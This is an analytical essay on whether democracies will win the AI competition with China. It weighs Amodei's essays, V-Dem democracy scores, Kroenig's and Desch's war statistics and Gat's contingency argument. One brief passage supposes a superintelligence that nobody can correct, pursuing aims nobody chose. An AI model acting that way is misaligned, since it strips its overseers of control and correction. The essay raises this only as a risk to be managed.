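# Will Democracies Win the Competition for Advanced AI?

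## What it means to expect democracies to win

States now compete over artificial intelligence (AI), above all the United States and China. American companies have built the most capable systems so far, and Chinese companies are not far behind. Many writers on this rivalry expect liberal democracies to develop the most powerful systems first and then set the terms on which everyone else uses them. Some argue for this view, but more often they assume it, for instance by making the leading laboratory in a forecast American without comment.

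### A prediction, a value judgement and a conditional claim

Someone who talks about democracies winning may mean that they *will* win (a prediction), that they *should* win (a value judgement), or that they *can* win if they take certain steps (a conditional claim). The prediction depends on facts about who is ahead and who is gaining. The value judgement depends on moral argument and on what each kind of government would probably do with the technology. The conditional claim needs evidence that the proposed steps would work, but such evidence wouldn't show that any government will take them.

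Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes two of these claims in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but does not predict that democracies will win. He thinks it very important that democracies have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. He proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead and offers the benefits to states that join. If everything goes well, he hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed. But he calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and he sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy in the way he thinks it favours human health.

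Other texts make the misreading easier. In the summary of a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic declares that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead", which is a value judgement. The summary adds that democracies hold a substantial lead in chips, and the paper describes the present task as largely one of not squandering the advantage. Anthropic doesn't predict victory in those lines, but readers could naturally infer that democracies will win unless somebody blunders. The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) expresses the same thought when it calls the AI race "America's to lose". As a forecast, this is nearly impossible to refute, because any loss can be attributed to an American mistake.

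Testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. One could accept this causal claim without having a view on who will win or who deserves to.

The slogans are different from predictions. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement just after the January 2025 inauguration to tell Donald Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen has named Chinese global domination as the greatest risk of AI. Neither man was predicting an American victory, since people rarely campaign for an outcome they regard as settled. Transformer points out that the race story benefits the companies that tell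 it. It also benefits Anthropic, which sells AI and competes with Chinese laboratories. This is a reason to check such companies' figures, but it does not show that the figures are wrong.

### The basic terms

A liberal democracy is a state with competitive elections, enforceable individual rights and limits on the executive. An autocracy is a state whose citizens cannot remove their rulers by free elections. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, measures democracy with the help of more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), V-Dem combines two indices into a Liberal Democracy Index that runs from 0 to 1. The electoral index covers free and fair elections, universal suffrage, and freedom of speech, the media and association. The liberal index covers the rule of law,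 equal civil liberties, and the ability of courts and the legislature to check the executive.

A companion measure sorts countries into four types. The figures are for the end of 2025.

| Type | What defines it | Number of countries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair elections, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law | 31 | Japan |
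| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory suffrage and freedoms of expression and association | 56 | United Kingdom |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but too little freedom to make them free and fair | 57 | India |
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | China |

The borders between the types are uncertain because expert judgements have a margin of error. Nord and colleagues mark the countries that could just as easily be classified one type higher or lower.

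*Compute* means the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would reach about 4 percent of the total compute of its American rival Nvidia in 2026.

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Amodei's later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) repeats his suggestion that powerful AI might make sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year possible. If only one country grew at 10 percent a year for two decades, its economy would end up nearly seven times its original size, which would count as transformative.

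*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Chess programs already far exceed the world champion, but only at chess, while a superintelligence would also far exceed lawyers, weapons designers and diplomats at their work. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a looser term that usually means AI that roughly matches people at most such work.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the phrase in 2014. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the technology analyst Dan Wang on what such a lead might look like, such as an AI that could cripple an adversary's military command by cyberattack. The obvious historical comparison is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which began in 1945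 and lasted four years.

### Four conditions of a democratic victory

With these terms in hand, one can say what would have to happen for democracies to win in a sense worth caring about.

1. *Arrival*: a company or government in a democracy builds transformative AI before anyone in an autocracy does.
2. *Lead*: the advantage is large enough, and lasts long enough, to matter.
3. *Control*: people keep control of the systems.
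4. *Accountability*: the winning state remains a liberal democracy, and those who hold the systems answer to it.

Most of the familiar evidence, such as chip counts and test scores, concerns who reaches advanced AI first. Even on that question it needs care, because a lead in inputs is not the same as a lead in models. The Decoder notes that Chinese laboratories remain close to the frontier, although Huawei's 4 percent, from the same account, suggests a hopeless gap.

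Whether a lead matters depends on how far AI speeds up its own development. Amodei worries about a "runaway advantage": if each generation of AI helps to design the next, the front-runner may pull away permanently. Dan Wang doubts this. In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute piece, he puts China behind the United States "but not by years" and expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely even if an American one reaches superintelligence. Unless the advantage is decisive at once, he thinks the American monopoly will end as its nuclear monopoly did. Roggeveen argues that the order of arrival mattered enormously in the Second World War, which would have gone differently had Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union built the bomb first, but that it is much less clear whether coming second, third or fourth made such a difference during the Cold War. A six-month lead might therefore be decisive or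 matter very little, and anyone who cites one should say which they expect.

Control is a separate problem, and Amodei lists risks from the AI itself apart from the risk that states misuse it. If an American laboratory builds a superintelligence that nobody can correct and that pursues aims nobody chose, no democracy has won. Evidence about control comes from studies of how models behave and whether their makers can oversee them, not from how many chips a country has.

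Accountability can fail in two ways. First, the government may turn the systems on its own citizens. Amodei ranks democracies with strong AI second among the actors whose abuse of AI he fears, after the Chinese Communist Party. He reasons that repression has always needed many people to carry out orders, and people sometimes refuse, but repression with AI tools needs far fewer people. Second, elections and courts may remain in place while the systems belong to a company that neither can direct. Amodei ranks AI companies fourth, behind non-democratic states with large data centres, and concedes that this is awkward to say as the head of one.

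Good news about one condition is therefore weak evidence about the rest. If export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making machines to particular countries, worked perfectly against China, democracies would be more likely to develop advanced AI first, and their lead would probably be longer. But that success would not show whether engineers can control the AI they build, or whether Congress could restrain a president who commanded it.

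These conditions can conflict. A laboratory that skips three months of safety testing is more likely to develop advanced AI first but less likely to keep control of it. A larger lead gives a country more power over rivals abroad, and quite possibly over its own citizens. Von Knebel (2026) suggests a deeper conflict in *Tearing at the Seams?*, arguing that rulers extended the vote partly because they needed large armies of willing citizens and, later, an educated workforce, and that automation may end both needs. If he is right, the technology that brings victory abroad also removes one of the reasons for sharing power at home. His evidence is a review of existing studies, and he admits that many of them use small samples, so his argument is better read as a serious hypothesis than as a finding, but it is enough to show that a democracy's past successes do not guarantee that it will stay democratic.

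Democracies win in the full sense only if all four conditions hold, so the probability of such a win can be no higher than that of the least likely condition.

### What "democracies" and "autocracies" usually mean

In practice, "democracies" tends to mean the United States and its allies, and "autocracies" tends to mean China. This shorthand is fairly reasonable. The leading AI companies are American, and the supply chain for advanced chips runs through friendly states: Nvidia designs the chips in the United States, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and ASML makes the essential machines in the Netherlands. Amodei says he singles out China because, more than any other country, it combines skill in AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Most other autocracies have no company that produces frontier models, the most capable AI models.

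One problem with the shorthand is that Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy. Its score on their index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries between 2024 and 2025. They now class it as an electoral democracy, though they note that it could still belong in the higher group, and they judge its 2024 elections free and fair. Expert scoring is open to dispute, but on this measure the country with the best chance of developing advanced AI first does not, at present, clearly meet the accountability condition. A writer who equates "America wins" with "liberal democracy wins" is assuming that it does.

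The allies are also a mixed group. V-Dem classifies Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands as liberal democracies, and Britain and Canada as electoral ones. Their citizens don't vote in American elections, so even an American government fully accountable to its own voters would not be accountable to them. V-Dem classifies India, which many people would count on the democratic side, as an electoral autocracy. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where American companies have announced large data centres, are closed autocracies. Autocracies hold 74 percent of the world's population, and most of those people live outside China, so describing the contest as one between "the democracies" and "China" leaves out a large part of humanity.

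A polemic in the magazine Current Affairs accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. The criticism is somewhat fair to the entente strategy but unfair to his later essay, which ranks democratic governments high among the dangers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* finds the same ambivalence in his June 2026 essay, which treats the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of tyranny.

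There are four main positions on this question. Some hold that free societies have a structural advantage because of their form of government, an idea familiar from Francis Fukuyama's "end of history". Others reply that past democratic victories depended on circumstances that could easily have been different or that AI may now remove. Amodei and others who favor an "entente" strategy believe that democracies can win but must deliberately build their lead through chips, alliances and speed. A fourth group rejects the framing of a race between regimes. The physicist Max Tegmark takes this position in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, where he argues that the entente strategy is against America's own security interests.

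## The argument that free societies have a built-in advantage

Some writers think free societies have a structural advantage, meaning that they would tend to win even if they were no bigger, better placed or luckier than their rivals. If these writers are right, the advantage is a reason to expect democracies to lead in AI, separate from how many chips they have.

### Fukuyama on markets and democracy

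The best-known version comes from *Have We Reached the End of History?*, a lecture the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (1989) gave nine months before the Berlin Wall fell. He suggested that humanity might have reached the end point of its ideological evolution, with Western liberal democracy as the final form of government. He used "history" in the philosopher Hegel's sense, the succession of ideas about how to organise society, so he could accept that wars and crises would continue. He argued that fascism and communism, liberalism's two great challengers in the twentieth century, had both lost their power to convince. He thought liberalism had won "primarily in the realm of ideas" and that its victory was incomplete in the material world. He didn't expect Russia or China to become liberal societies soon, and his thesis required only that they stop claiming to represent a higher form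 of society.

The lecture only hints at why all societies should move in one direction. In a footnote, for instance, Fukuyama attributes the Soviet reforms of the 1980s in good measure to Moscow's insecurity about military technology. Fukuyama (1992), in *The End of History and the Last Man*, turned this hint into a general mechanism. Science is cumulative, because people who have learned to make steel or semiconductors rarely forget how. States that master it also get better weapons, so a state that wants to stay independent has to acquire the technology. That requires engineers, schools, a working tax system and workers who can move to where the factories are. Japan rebuilt itself this way after American warships forced open its ports in the 1850s.

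Societies that escape conquest face a different pressure, because people want what modern industry produces. In a passage that Law & Liberty quotes, Fukuyama writes that those not defeated by superior weapons were "seduced by the glittering material world" of modern science. He thinks central planners cannot run an advanced economy, so he expects both pressures to push states towards markets.

Neither pressure leads to elections. A state can have engineers, tax collectors and markets without letting anyone vote. In the lecture, Fukuyama rejects the view that liberal economics inevitably produces liberal politics. In the book, he uses competition to explain why countries industrialise, but he explains democracy by the human desire for recognition as a free and equal person. People who are educated and fairly well off come to resent a government that treats them like children, and they demand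 a say. One of his examples is South Korea, whose growing middle class found it intolerable to live under a military regime when nearby Japan had had parliamentary government for over forty years.

In China, only the first explanation has held so far. Fukuyama noted in 1989 that more than 20,000 Chinese students, nearly all children of the elite, were studying in the West. He doubted that, once they ran the country, they would accept China being the only country in Asia untouched by the democratic trend. Nearly four decades later, China is far richer but still an autocracy.

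Fukuyama also says in the lecture that fascism died as an idea because it failed, not because everyone found it revolting, since plenty of people had endorsed it while it looked like the wave of the future. But if defeat discredited fascism, then the appeal of an idea depends partly on who wins. An autocracy that gained a decisive lead in AI could make autocracy appealing again. One therefore can't use Fukuyama's thesis to predict who will win the AI contest, because an autocratic win could overturn it.

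### Why openness might make a country stronger

In *The Return of Great Power Rivalry* (2020), Georgetown University political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that democracies have "a built-in advantage" in long contests between great powers, and he predicts that the United States will remain the leading state for the foreseeable future. Few prominent writers go this far. He reasons that democracies do better in economics, diplomacy and war, so they should also do better overall. This reasoning draws on several older arguments, some of which are about markets or courts rather than elections.

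The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central authority can gather the knowledge it would need to run an economy. Much of that knowledge is local and soon out of date. A shipper, for example, may know that a vessel is about to sail half empty. Prices allow people to use such knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin although none of them has heard of the mine. A planner would have to find out about the mine, the manufacturers and every possible substitute, and by then the facts would have changed. The same reasoning applies to research, because when nobody knows which approach to AI will work, a country with many independent laboratories and investors will try more approaches than a ministry would.

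This is an argument for markets, though, and autocracies can have markets. China has relied on them heavily since it began its reforms in 1978. DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose models alarmed American investors in January 2025, grew out of a hedge fund and not a government plan. Hayek gives people a good reason to bet against the Soviet Union, and a much weaker one to bet against China. (Some writers also think that AI could supply planners with the knowledge that Hayek thought they lacked.)

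The philosopher Karl Popper made a political argument in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He treated government policies as something like scientific hypotheses, which are often wrong and can be improved only if people are free to criticise them. He valued democracy less because the people rule than because they can remove bad rulers without bloodshed. China's Great Leap Forward shows what can happen when people can neither criticise policies nor remove their rulers. Officials who feared punishment reported harvests that did not exist, the state based its share of the grain on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Kroenig similarly writes that free information and open debate help democratic leaders make better decisions.

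Popper's mechanism is limited in the competition for AI because criticism corrects mistakes only after somebody has made them, and the correction can take years. The United States took most of a decade to leave Vietnam after sending in large ground forces. A society that corrects its errors will do better over a century than one that doesn't, but it may still make the decisive error in a given year.

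Kroenig relies on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson for his claim that democracies grow faster in the long run. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), they argue that lasting growth requires secure property, so that inventors can keep what they earn, and open entry for new firms, even if those firms ruin established businesses. Rulers often dislike open entry. The book gives the example of William Lee, who showed Elizabeth I of England a stocking-knitting machine in 1589. She refused him a patent because she feared it would put her subjects out of work. Where many groups share power, it is harder for any one of them to block such a machine. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that an autocracy can grow quickly for decades by adopting technology from elsewhere, but they expect growth to fade once the country has to invent for itself.

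This argument has some merit. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in public. After seeing this, an entrepreneur would reasonably hesitate to build anything the Communist Party might regard as a threat. Yet this discouragement evidently hasn't prevented Chinese laboratories from coming close to the frontier in AI since then.

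Kroenig also thinks open countries attract talent. The classic example is the physicists who fled fascist Europe and helped build the American atomic bomb. But openness to foreigners is a policy that democracies and autocracies alike can adopt or abandon. Most residents of the United Arab Emirates, a closed autocracy, are foreigners, while Japan, a liberal democracy, long admitted very few immigrants. Attracting scientists looks more like an American advantage than a democratic one, and a change in visa rules could reduce it within a few years.

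Alliances come closer to being a structural advantage. Kroenig argues that democracies have larger and longer-lasting alliances because constraints on the executive make them more reliable partners. A ruler whom no court or legislature constrains can break a promise overnight. He counts more than 30 wealthy and well-governed allies of the United States, a group with 59 percent of world economic output, whereas China has one formal ally, North Korea. This matters for AI because the United States relies on friendly states for its chips. But if Kroenig is right that allies trust democracies because of these constraints, the recent fall in America's V-Dem score gives them less reason to trust the United States.

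Kroenig argues that free societies have a military advantage because autocrats have to fear their own officers and citizens. So they promote loyal commanders over able ones and spend heavily on controlling the population. He says China and Russia both spend more on domestic security than on their armed forces, while the United States spends twice as much on its military as on domestic security.

Kroenig lists several supposed advantages of autocracies: they can decide quickly and boldly, plan for the long term and keep secrets. He replies that dictators are fickle. Mao Zedong, he says, faced few constraints and went from one failed plan to the next. This is a good reply to the claim about planning but a weaker one to the claim about speed. A government that can approve a power station in months rather than years has an advantage in building data centres, even if it also approves some useless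 power stations.

Both sides of this debate may also overrate the type of regime. The American Interest's *The Return of Great Power Rivalry* (2020), a favourable review of the book, cites Fukuyama's later view that democracies had no clear-cut advantage in handling COVID-19 and that state capacity mattered more. South Korea, Taiwan and Germany coped well at the time, other democracies didn't, and a few non-democracies made progress too. The reviewer fairly defends Kroenig on the ground that his subject is the overall balance of power, not public health. But a country that wants to lead in AI must also build power lines, train engineers and guard its laboratories, and these tasks, like managing an epidemic, may depend more on state capacity than on the type of regime.

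### Kroenig's historical evidence

Kroenig tests his theory on seven rivalries from the ancient world to the Cold War, counting Britain's contests with France and Germany separately.

| More open state | Main rivals | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | Sparta | 499–404 BC | Sparta defeated Athens |
| Roman Republic | Carthage, Macedon | 496–146 BC | Rome conquered both |
| Venice | Byzantine Empire, Genoa, Milan | AD 697–1559 | Venice became a leading Mediterranean power |
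| Dutch Republic | Spanish Empire | 1568–1713 | The Dutch won independence and led world trade |
| Britain | France, then Germany | 1688–1945 | Britain was on the winning side in 1815, 1918 and 1945 |
| United States | Soviet Union | 1945–1991 | The Soviet Union dissolved |

Athens is the obvious difficulty for this argument because it lost to a more authoritarian rival. For centuries, people who doubted that democracies could fight cited its defeat. Athens did become remarkably powerful for a single city, but saying that free societies become powerful is a weaker claim than saying that they win.

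The older winners are also far from modern democracies. A closed class of noble families governed Venice, and Rome was a slave society in which a small elite dominated politics. Kroenig's claim is that the *more open* of two rivals tends to do better, which gives him more cases but ties the argument less closely to modern liberal democracy. His list also leaves out much of history, including the Qin, the Mongols and the Ottomans, who all built the strongest states in their regions without anything like open politics, and Macedon, which conquered democratic Athens in 338 BC.

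Kroenig's statistics avoid some of these problems because they cover all states from 1815 to 2010. He measures power with the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a country's share of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military spending and soldiers. He measures openness with the Polity index, which runs from −10 for the most autocratic states to +10 for the most democratic. He reports that 28 percent of democracies had at least one percent of global power, compared with 20 percent of autocracies, and that 16 percent of democracies were major powers, compared with 7 percent of autocracies. He also reports that the leading power was a democracy in 84 percent of cases.

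If each case is one year, the last number amounts to about 165 of 196 years. But the leading power does not change every year, so these are repeated observations of only two countries. Kroenig's own list of leaders, which he takes from the political scientists Karen Rasler and William Thompson, contains only Britain until 1945 and the United States afterwards for this period. No other democracy was a plausible candidate. The two cases are also not fully independent, because the United States began as a group of British colonies and inherited much of Britain's law.

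The fact that both leading countries are democracies is weak evidence that democracy gives a country an advantage. If regime type made no difference, and half of the countries with a chance of leading were democracies, both leaders would still be democracies one time in four by chance.

Britain was also a doubtful democracy for much of the period. In 1815 only a small minority of British men could vote, and women did not gain the vote on equal terms until 1928. The Polity index scores countries on competition for office and limits on the executive, but not on how many people may vote. If democracy required something close to universal suffrage, much of Britain's time in the lead would not count as democratic leadership.

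The smaller gaps, 28 versus 20 percent and 16 versus 7 percent, are better evidence because they are based on more countries. They are consistent with a modest advantage for democracies, but they do not show that democracy caused it, since a rich country with safe borders may find it easier to become both powerful and democratic.

### Do democracies win more of their wars?

There have been many more wars than leading powers, so war is a better place to look for a statistical pattern. David Lake's article "Powerful Pacifists" (1992) and Dan Reiter and Allan Stam's book *Democracies at War* (2002) dominate the debate. Both combine democracy scores from the Polity index with the Correlates of War data, a catalogue of wars since the early nineteenth century. Lake looked at states with a score of at least 6. Reiter and Stam asked whether a higher score made victory more likely, controlling for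 factors such as military strength and terrain. A war between two autocracies can therefore count as evidence in their study if one was less autocratic than the other.

In *Democracy and Victory*, Desch (2002) repeated both counts on updated data before criticising them. He found 31 wars involving democracies using Lake's method. Three were draws, and democracies won 23 of the other 28, or 82 percent. He found 75 wars using Reiter and Stam's method, but excluded 24 because of draws, missing data, equal scores or continued fighting. The more democratic side won 36 of the remaining 51, or 71 percent.

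Those who take these figures at face value offer two explanations. Democratic leaders may choose their wars more carefully, because voters punish leaders who start a war and lose it. Or democracies may fight better, because they have larger economies, stronger alliances, franker advice or more committed soldiers.

Desch, a political scientist then at the University of Kentucky, rejects both and concludes that regime type hardly matters. He starts with the coding. In Lake's data the Second World War is a single democratic victory, but Desch divides it into three wars. In the Battle of France in 1940, Germany quickly defeated a group of democracies that were slightly stronger than it was on paper. In the European war that followed, roughly 85 percent of the German army was on the eastern front for most of the time, so the Soviet Union did most of the work. In the Pacific the Allies had thirteen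 times Japan's iron and steel production and ten times its population, and hardly needed a better form of government. (The historian Azar Gat builds a rival account of the twentieth century on this sort of imbalance.)

Desch then removes the wars he considers unfair tests: those in which a non-democratic ally supplied most of the strength, those in which one side was more than twice as strong on two of three measures, and those that mattered far more to one side than to the other. That leaves 21 of the 75 wars. The more democratic side won 12 of them, or 57 percent. A fair coin would produce 12 or more heads in 21 tosses about a third of the time. Nine of the 21 wars had at least one clearly democratic participant, and democracies won six of those.

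But this result is weaker than it looks. Desch also ran a statistical model on the data before and after his corrections. In the full set of 197 observations, the coefficient for democracy is 0.036 and statistically significant. In the reduced set of 34, it is still 0.036 but no longer significant, because Desch dropped more than four-fifths of the data and the estimate became less certain. The fair fights are too few to show whether regime type makes a difference.

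One could also object that his exclusions hide part of democracy's advantage. If democracies tend to be richer, to gather strong allies and to attack only weak opponents, they should win many lopsided victories, and excluding those to make the comparison fair also removes the advantage. Desch anticipates this objection and says that mismatches should count only if democracy caused the imbalance, which he doubts. In his view, scholars have more evidence that wealth leads to democracy than the reverse, and the best study he knows of finds that democracies are no better than other states at turning wealth into military power.

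Desch's strongest argument is that three countries account for most of the democratic victories, and something else about them could explain their success. Britain, Israel and the United States make up about 56 percent of the cases involving the most democratic states in Reiter and Stam's data, and 75 percent of those states' victories. Since 1648, by his count, Britain has won 35 of 43 wars and France 18 of 31. Many of the British victories came long before most Britons could vote. He suggests that wealth, the sea and plentiful allies helped Britain both to win wars and to become a democracy. If so, democracy and victory are correlated without either causing the other.

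He is less convincing when he compares the size of the effects. For a state that starts a war, he calculates that one more point of democracy raises the chance of winning by about 0.03, whereas the corresponding figure for military capabilities is 1.48. These numbers have different units. A probability cannot rise by more than 1, so the figure for capabilities only makes sense for changes much smaller than a full unit. One point of democracy, on the other hand, is a single step on a 21-point scale. Over the twenty steps from complete autocracy to complete democracy, 0.03 per step would add up to roughly half, which is a large effect. (This is a crude calculation, since the effect need not be the same at every step.)

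Lake and others replied to Desch in the same journal in 2003. In the exchange, *Democracy and Victory: Fair Fights or Food Fights?*, the political scientist Ajin Choi disputes Desch's claim that democratic allies are no more likely to win than other allies, and presents evidence that alliances of democracies are more effective. Desch had pointed out that purely democratic alliances were rare, making up about 3 percent of all alliances between the world wars and 11 percent from 1946 to 1965. He found only one war that an all-democratic alliance won, the Sinai campaign of 1956, and even that case is debatable. Both claims can be true, since democracies can be good allies even if they have mostly fought beside autocracies. But the democracies' greatest victory, in World War II, depended heavily on Stalin's Soviet Union, which is awkward for the theory.

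Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, disputed the idea that democratic leaders choose their wars well. He reanalysed Reiter and Stam's data, treating draws as a possible outcome and separating states that joined a war already under way from those that started it or were its first targets. In this analysis, democracies were not significantly more likely to win, whether or not they had started the war. He also studied Lyndon Johnson's decision to escalate in Vietnam. Johnson doubted that the United States could win, but he feared that seeming to give up would hurt him politically at home. An elected leader's fear of voters, which is supposed to keep him out of bad wars, may thus lead him into one.

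Nobody in this debate disputes that democracies have won more wars than they have lost. It is unclear how much of this record is due to democracy, and the answer depends on a few coding decisions. Desch does not argue that democracies fight badly. The evidence is about as consistent with a moderate advantage as with no advantage, and it gives little support to the old fear that democracies are too soft to defend themselves.

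### From a long-run tendency to a short contest

Even if the advantage is real, most of the mechanisms behind it build up their effects slowly. If democracy added one percentage point a year to economic growth, a democracy would be about 5 percent richer after five years than an autocracy that started out equally rich, and more than two and a half times as rich after a century. Correcting mistakes, building a reputation for keeping promises and replacing old firms with better ones are also slow. Kroenig's rivalries are long too, and the shortest, the Cold War, lasted 46 years.

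The side that eventually loses a long rivalry can still win important contests within it. The Soviet Union lost the Cold War, but it put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first human in 1961. If rivals can copy advanced AI within a year or two, the competition will resemble the Cold War, and Kroenig's theory that democracies have a structural advantage is relevant. But if the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, the competition will resemble the race for the first satellite, except that the loser may never get a chance to catch up.

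This evidence supports very little confidence in a forecast for a single short contest. The democratic side would have a 57 percent chance if the AI race were treated as another of Desch's fair fights, or 71 percent using the full count from Reiter and Stam's method. Neither number deserves much weight, because there's no good reason to think that a race between laboratories is a random draw from the wars of the last two centuries. Both numbers also concern only who wins, and none of this work provides evidence that people would keep control of the AI or that a victorious democracy would remain a democracy.

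Kroenig's assessment of China shows how a long-run theory can mislead about the near term. He questioned Chinese innovation and judged that China could not compete in high-end strategic technologies, but Chinese AI laboratories are now close behind American ones. His theory may still prove right by 2060, but a policymaker who relied on it in 2020 would have underestimated the competition.

For the next few years, it makes more sense to look at what each country already has. If open institutions helped the United States gain scientists, investors and allies in the chip industry, that benefit is already reflected in its researchers, funding and chip supply. An analyst who counts these and then adds a further advantage for being a democracy is probably counting the same advantage twice.

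## The argument that past democratic victories were contingent

Liberal democracies were on the winning side in both world wars and in the Cold War. In *The Return of Authoritarian Great Powers* (2007), the historian Azar Gat argues that they beat Germany and Japan because of circumstances that could easily have been different, above all the existence of a country as large as the United States, and not because of their form of government. If he is right, these victories are weak evidence of how democracies would fare against a large capitalist autocracy.

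### Gat's argument step by step

Like Fukuyama, Gat starts from the pressure that military competition puts on states to modernise. *The Authoritarian Challenge* (Plattner, 2010), a review of Gat's book *Victorious and Vulnerable*, explains that even the richest empires had to fear poorer but fiercer invaders until firearms gave the advantage to wealthier states. Gat thinks capitalism produces wealth better than any other system, but he doubts that it works better under democracy.

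Gat then asks why each of the losers lost. Germany and Japan were capitalist autocracies whose armies fought very well. Gat thinks they lost because they were medium-sized countries with limited resources, facing a much larger coalition. He does not think democracy inspired greater effort, since fascism was an exciting new creed in the 1930s and democracy looked tired. He also does not think shared values brought the winners together. Britain and France came close to war at the end of the nineteenth century and later became allies because they feared German power. Italy left its alliance with Germany in the First World War partly because, as a peninsula, it was vulnerable to the British navy.

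The Soviet Union was large enough to compete, and together with China it had the potential to be stronger than the whole democratic camp. Gat blames its defeat on central planning, which had managed early industrialisation and the mass production of weapons but was too rigid, and offered too few incentives, for a modern information economy. He regards this defeat as structural, but the structure at fault was the planned economy, which an autocracy can abandon while remaining an autocracy.

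The United States is the most important contingent factor in Gat's account. He writes that throughout the twentieth century its power exceeded that of the next two strongest states combined, so whichever side it joined had a decisive advantage. He considers it little more than chance that a liberal offshoot of Britain spread across a fertile and thinly populated continent. Without the United States, he thinks, democracy might well have lost, and later generations would have judged democracy as harshly as the Greeks did after Athens fell.

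His last step concerns the decades after 1945. Scholars of this period find that capitalist autocracies do well in the early stages of development but tend to become democracies once they are rich enough. Gat objects that the sample may be "polluted". With Germany and Japan crushed, small countries that chose capitalism could look only to the American-led camp for a model and for protection. They may have become democratic because of American influence rather than because wealth leads to democracy.

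### Output and mobilisation in the Second World War

One can check much of this against the estimates for the great powers that the economic historian Mark Harrison compiled in *The economics of World War II* (1998). Amounts are in 1990 dollars, adjusted for differences in price levels between countries.

| Country | Population in 1938 (millions) | Output per head in 1938 ($) | Total output in 1938 ($ billion) | Total output in 1942 ($ billion) |
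|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 130.5 | 6,134 | 800 | 1,235 |
| Soviet Union | 167.0 | 2,150 | 359 | 274 |
| Britain | 47.5 | 5,983 | 284 | 353 |
| Germany (without Austria) | 68.6 | 5,126 | 351 | 417 |
| Japan | 71.9 | 2,356 | 169 | 197 |
| Italy | 43.4 | 3,244 | 141 | 145 |

Gat is clearly right about the United States. Harrison's totals for 1942 are $1,862 billion for the Allied great powers and $903 billion for the Axis, which by then had the output of Austria and occupied France. Without the United States, the Allied total falls to $627 billion, about 30 percent less than the Axis. Even that figure overstates the strength Britain and the Soviet Union would have had alone, because both depended on American supplies. The First World War looks similar. Harrison (2004) finds in *Why the Rich Won* that the Allied great powers outweighed Germany and Austria-Hungary by 1.8 to 1 while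 Russia was among them, and by 2.5 to 1 after the United States had taken Russia's place.

"Too small" describes Germany better than Japan, however. The American economy of 1938 was about 2.3 times as large as Germany's, mostly because the United States had 1.9 times as many people, who were on average only a fifth richer. Japan had more people than Germany and more than half as many as the United States. Its economy was less than a quarter of the size of America's mainly because the average American produced 2.6 times as much as the average Japanese. Japan was poor as well as small, and poverty is the sort of weakness that better institutions might have cured. (Gat would reply that Japan was catching up, since none of the leading powers had grown faster since 1913.)

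The democracies did not win the Second World War by making a greater effort than their enemies. Times Higher Education's *Costly cogs of war* (1998) puts military spending in 1943 at close to half of national income in the United States and Japan, more than half in Britain, and about two-thirds in Germany and the Soviet Union. Applied to Harrison's output figures, these shares imply that the United States spent roughly two and a half times as much on the war as Germany, even though it spent a smaller share of its income.

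The eastern front complicates everyone's argument. In 1942 the Soviet economy was only two-thirds the size of Germany's, yet it produced about 24,000 tanks and self-propelled guns to Germany's 6,000. In two years, Stalin's government moved 44 percent of national output from civilian to military uses. Harrison attributes this partly to the command economy, especially collective farms, which prevented peasants from keeping their grain when the towns had nothing to sell them. In the First World War, Russian peasants had kept their grain, and the cities went hungry. So the command economy, which Gat blames for the Soviet defeat in the Cold War, helped win the Second World War on the front where Germany committed most of its army, though it did terrible harm in peacetime.

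Economic size mattered only because the war lasted long enough. Until about the end of 1941, Germany and Japan overwhelmed richer opponents through surprise, speed and skill. Harrison thinks that this phase ended without a decisive victory because of their own military failures, not a lack of resources. From 1942, economic size became the deciding factor. A better German campaign in 1941 could therefore have made the Allies' greater output irrelevant. Gat describes the luck that the United States existed on such a scale, but it was also luck that its allies held out until it could mobilise.

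Harrison's later paper offers some statistical support for Gat. Across twenty countries in the two wars, prewar output per head and which war it was together account for about three-fifths of the variation in how production changed. For fourteen countries, wealth, distance from the fighting and the Soviet command system account for more than four-fifths of the variation in how fast governments shifted resources to the war. Harrison concludes that leadership, governance and culture explain little of what remains.

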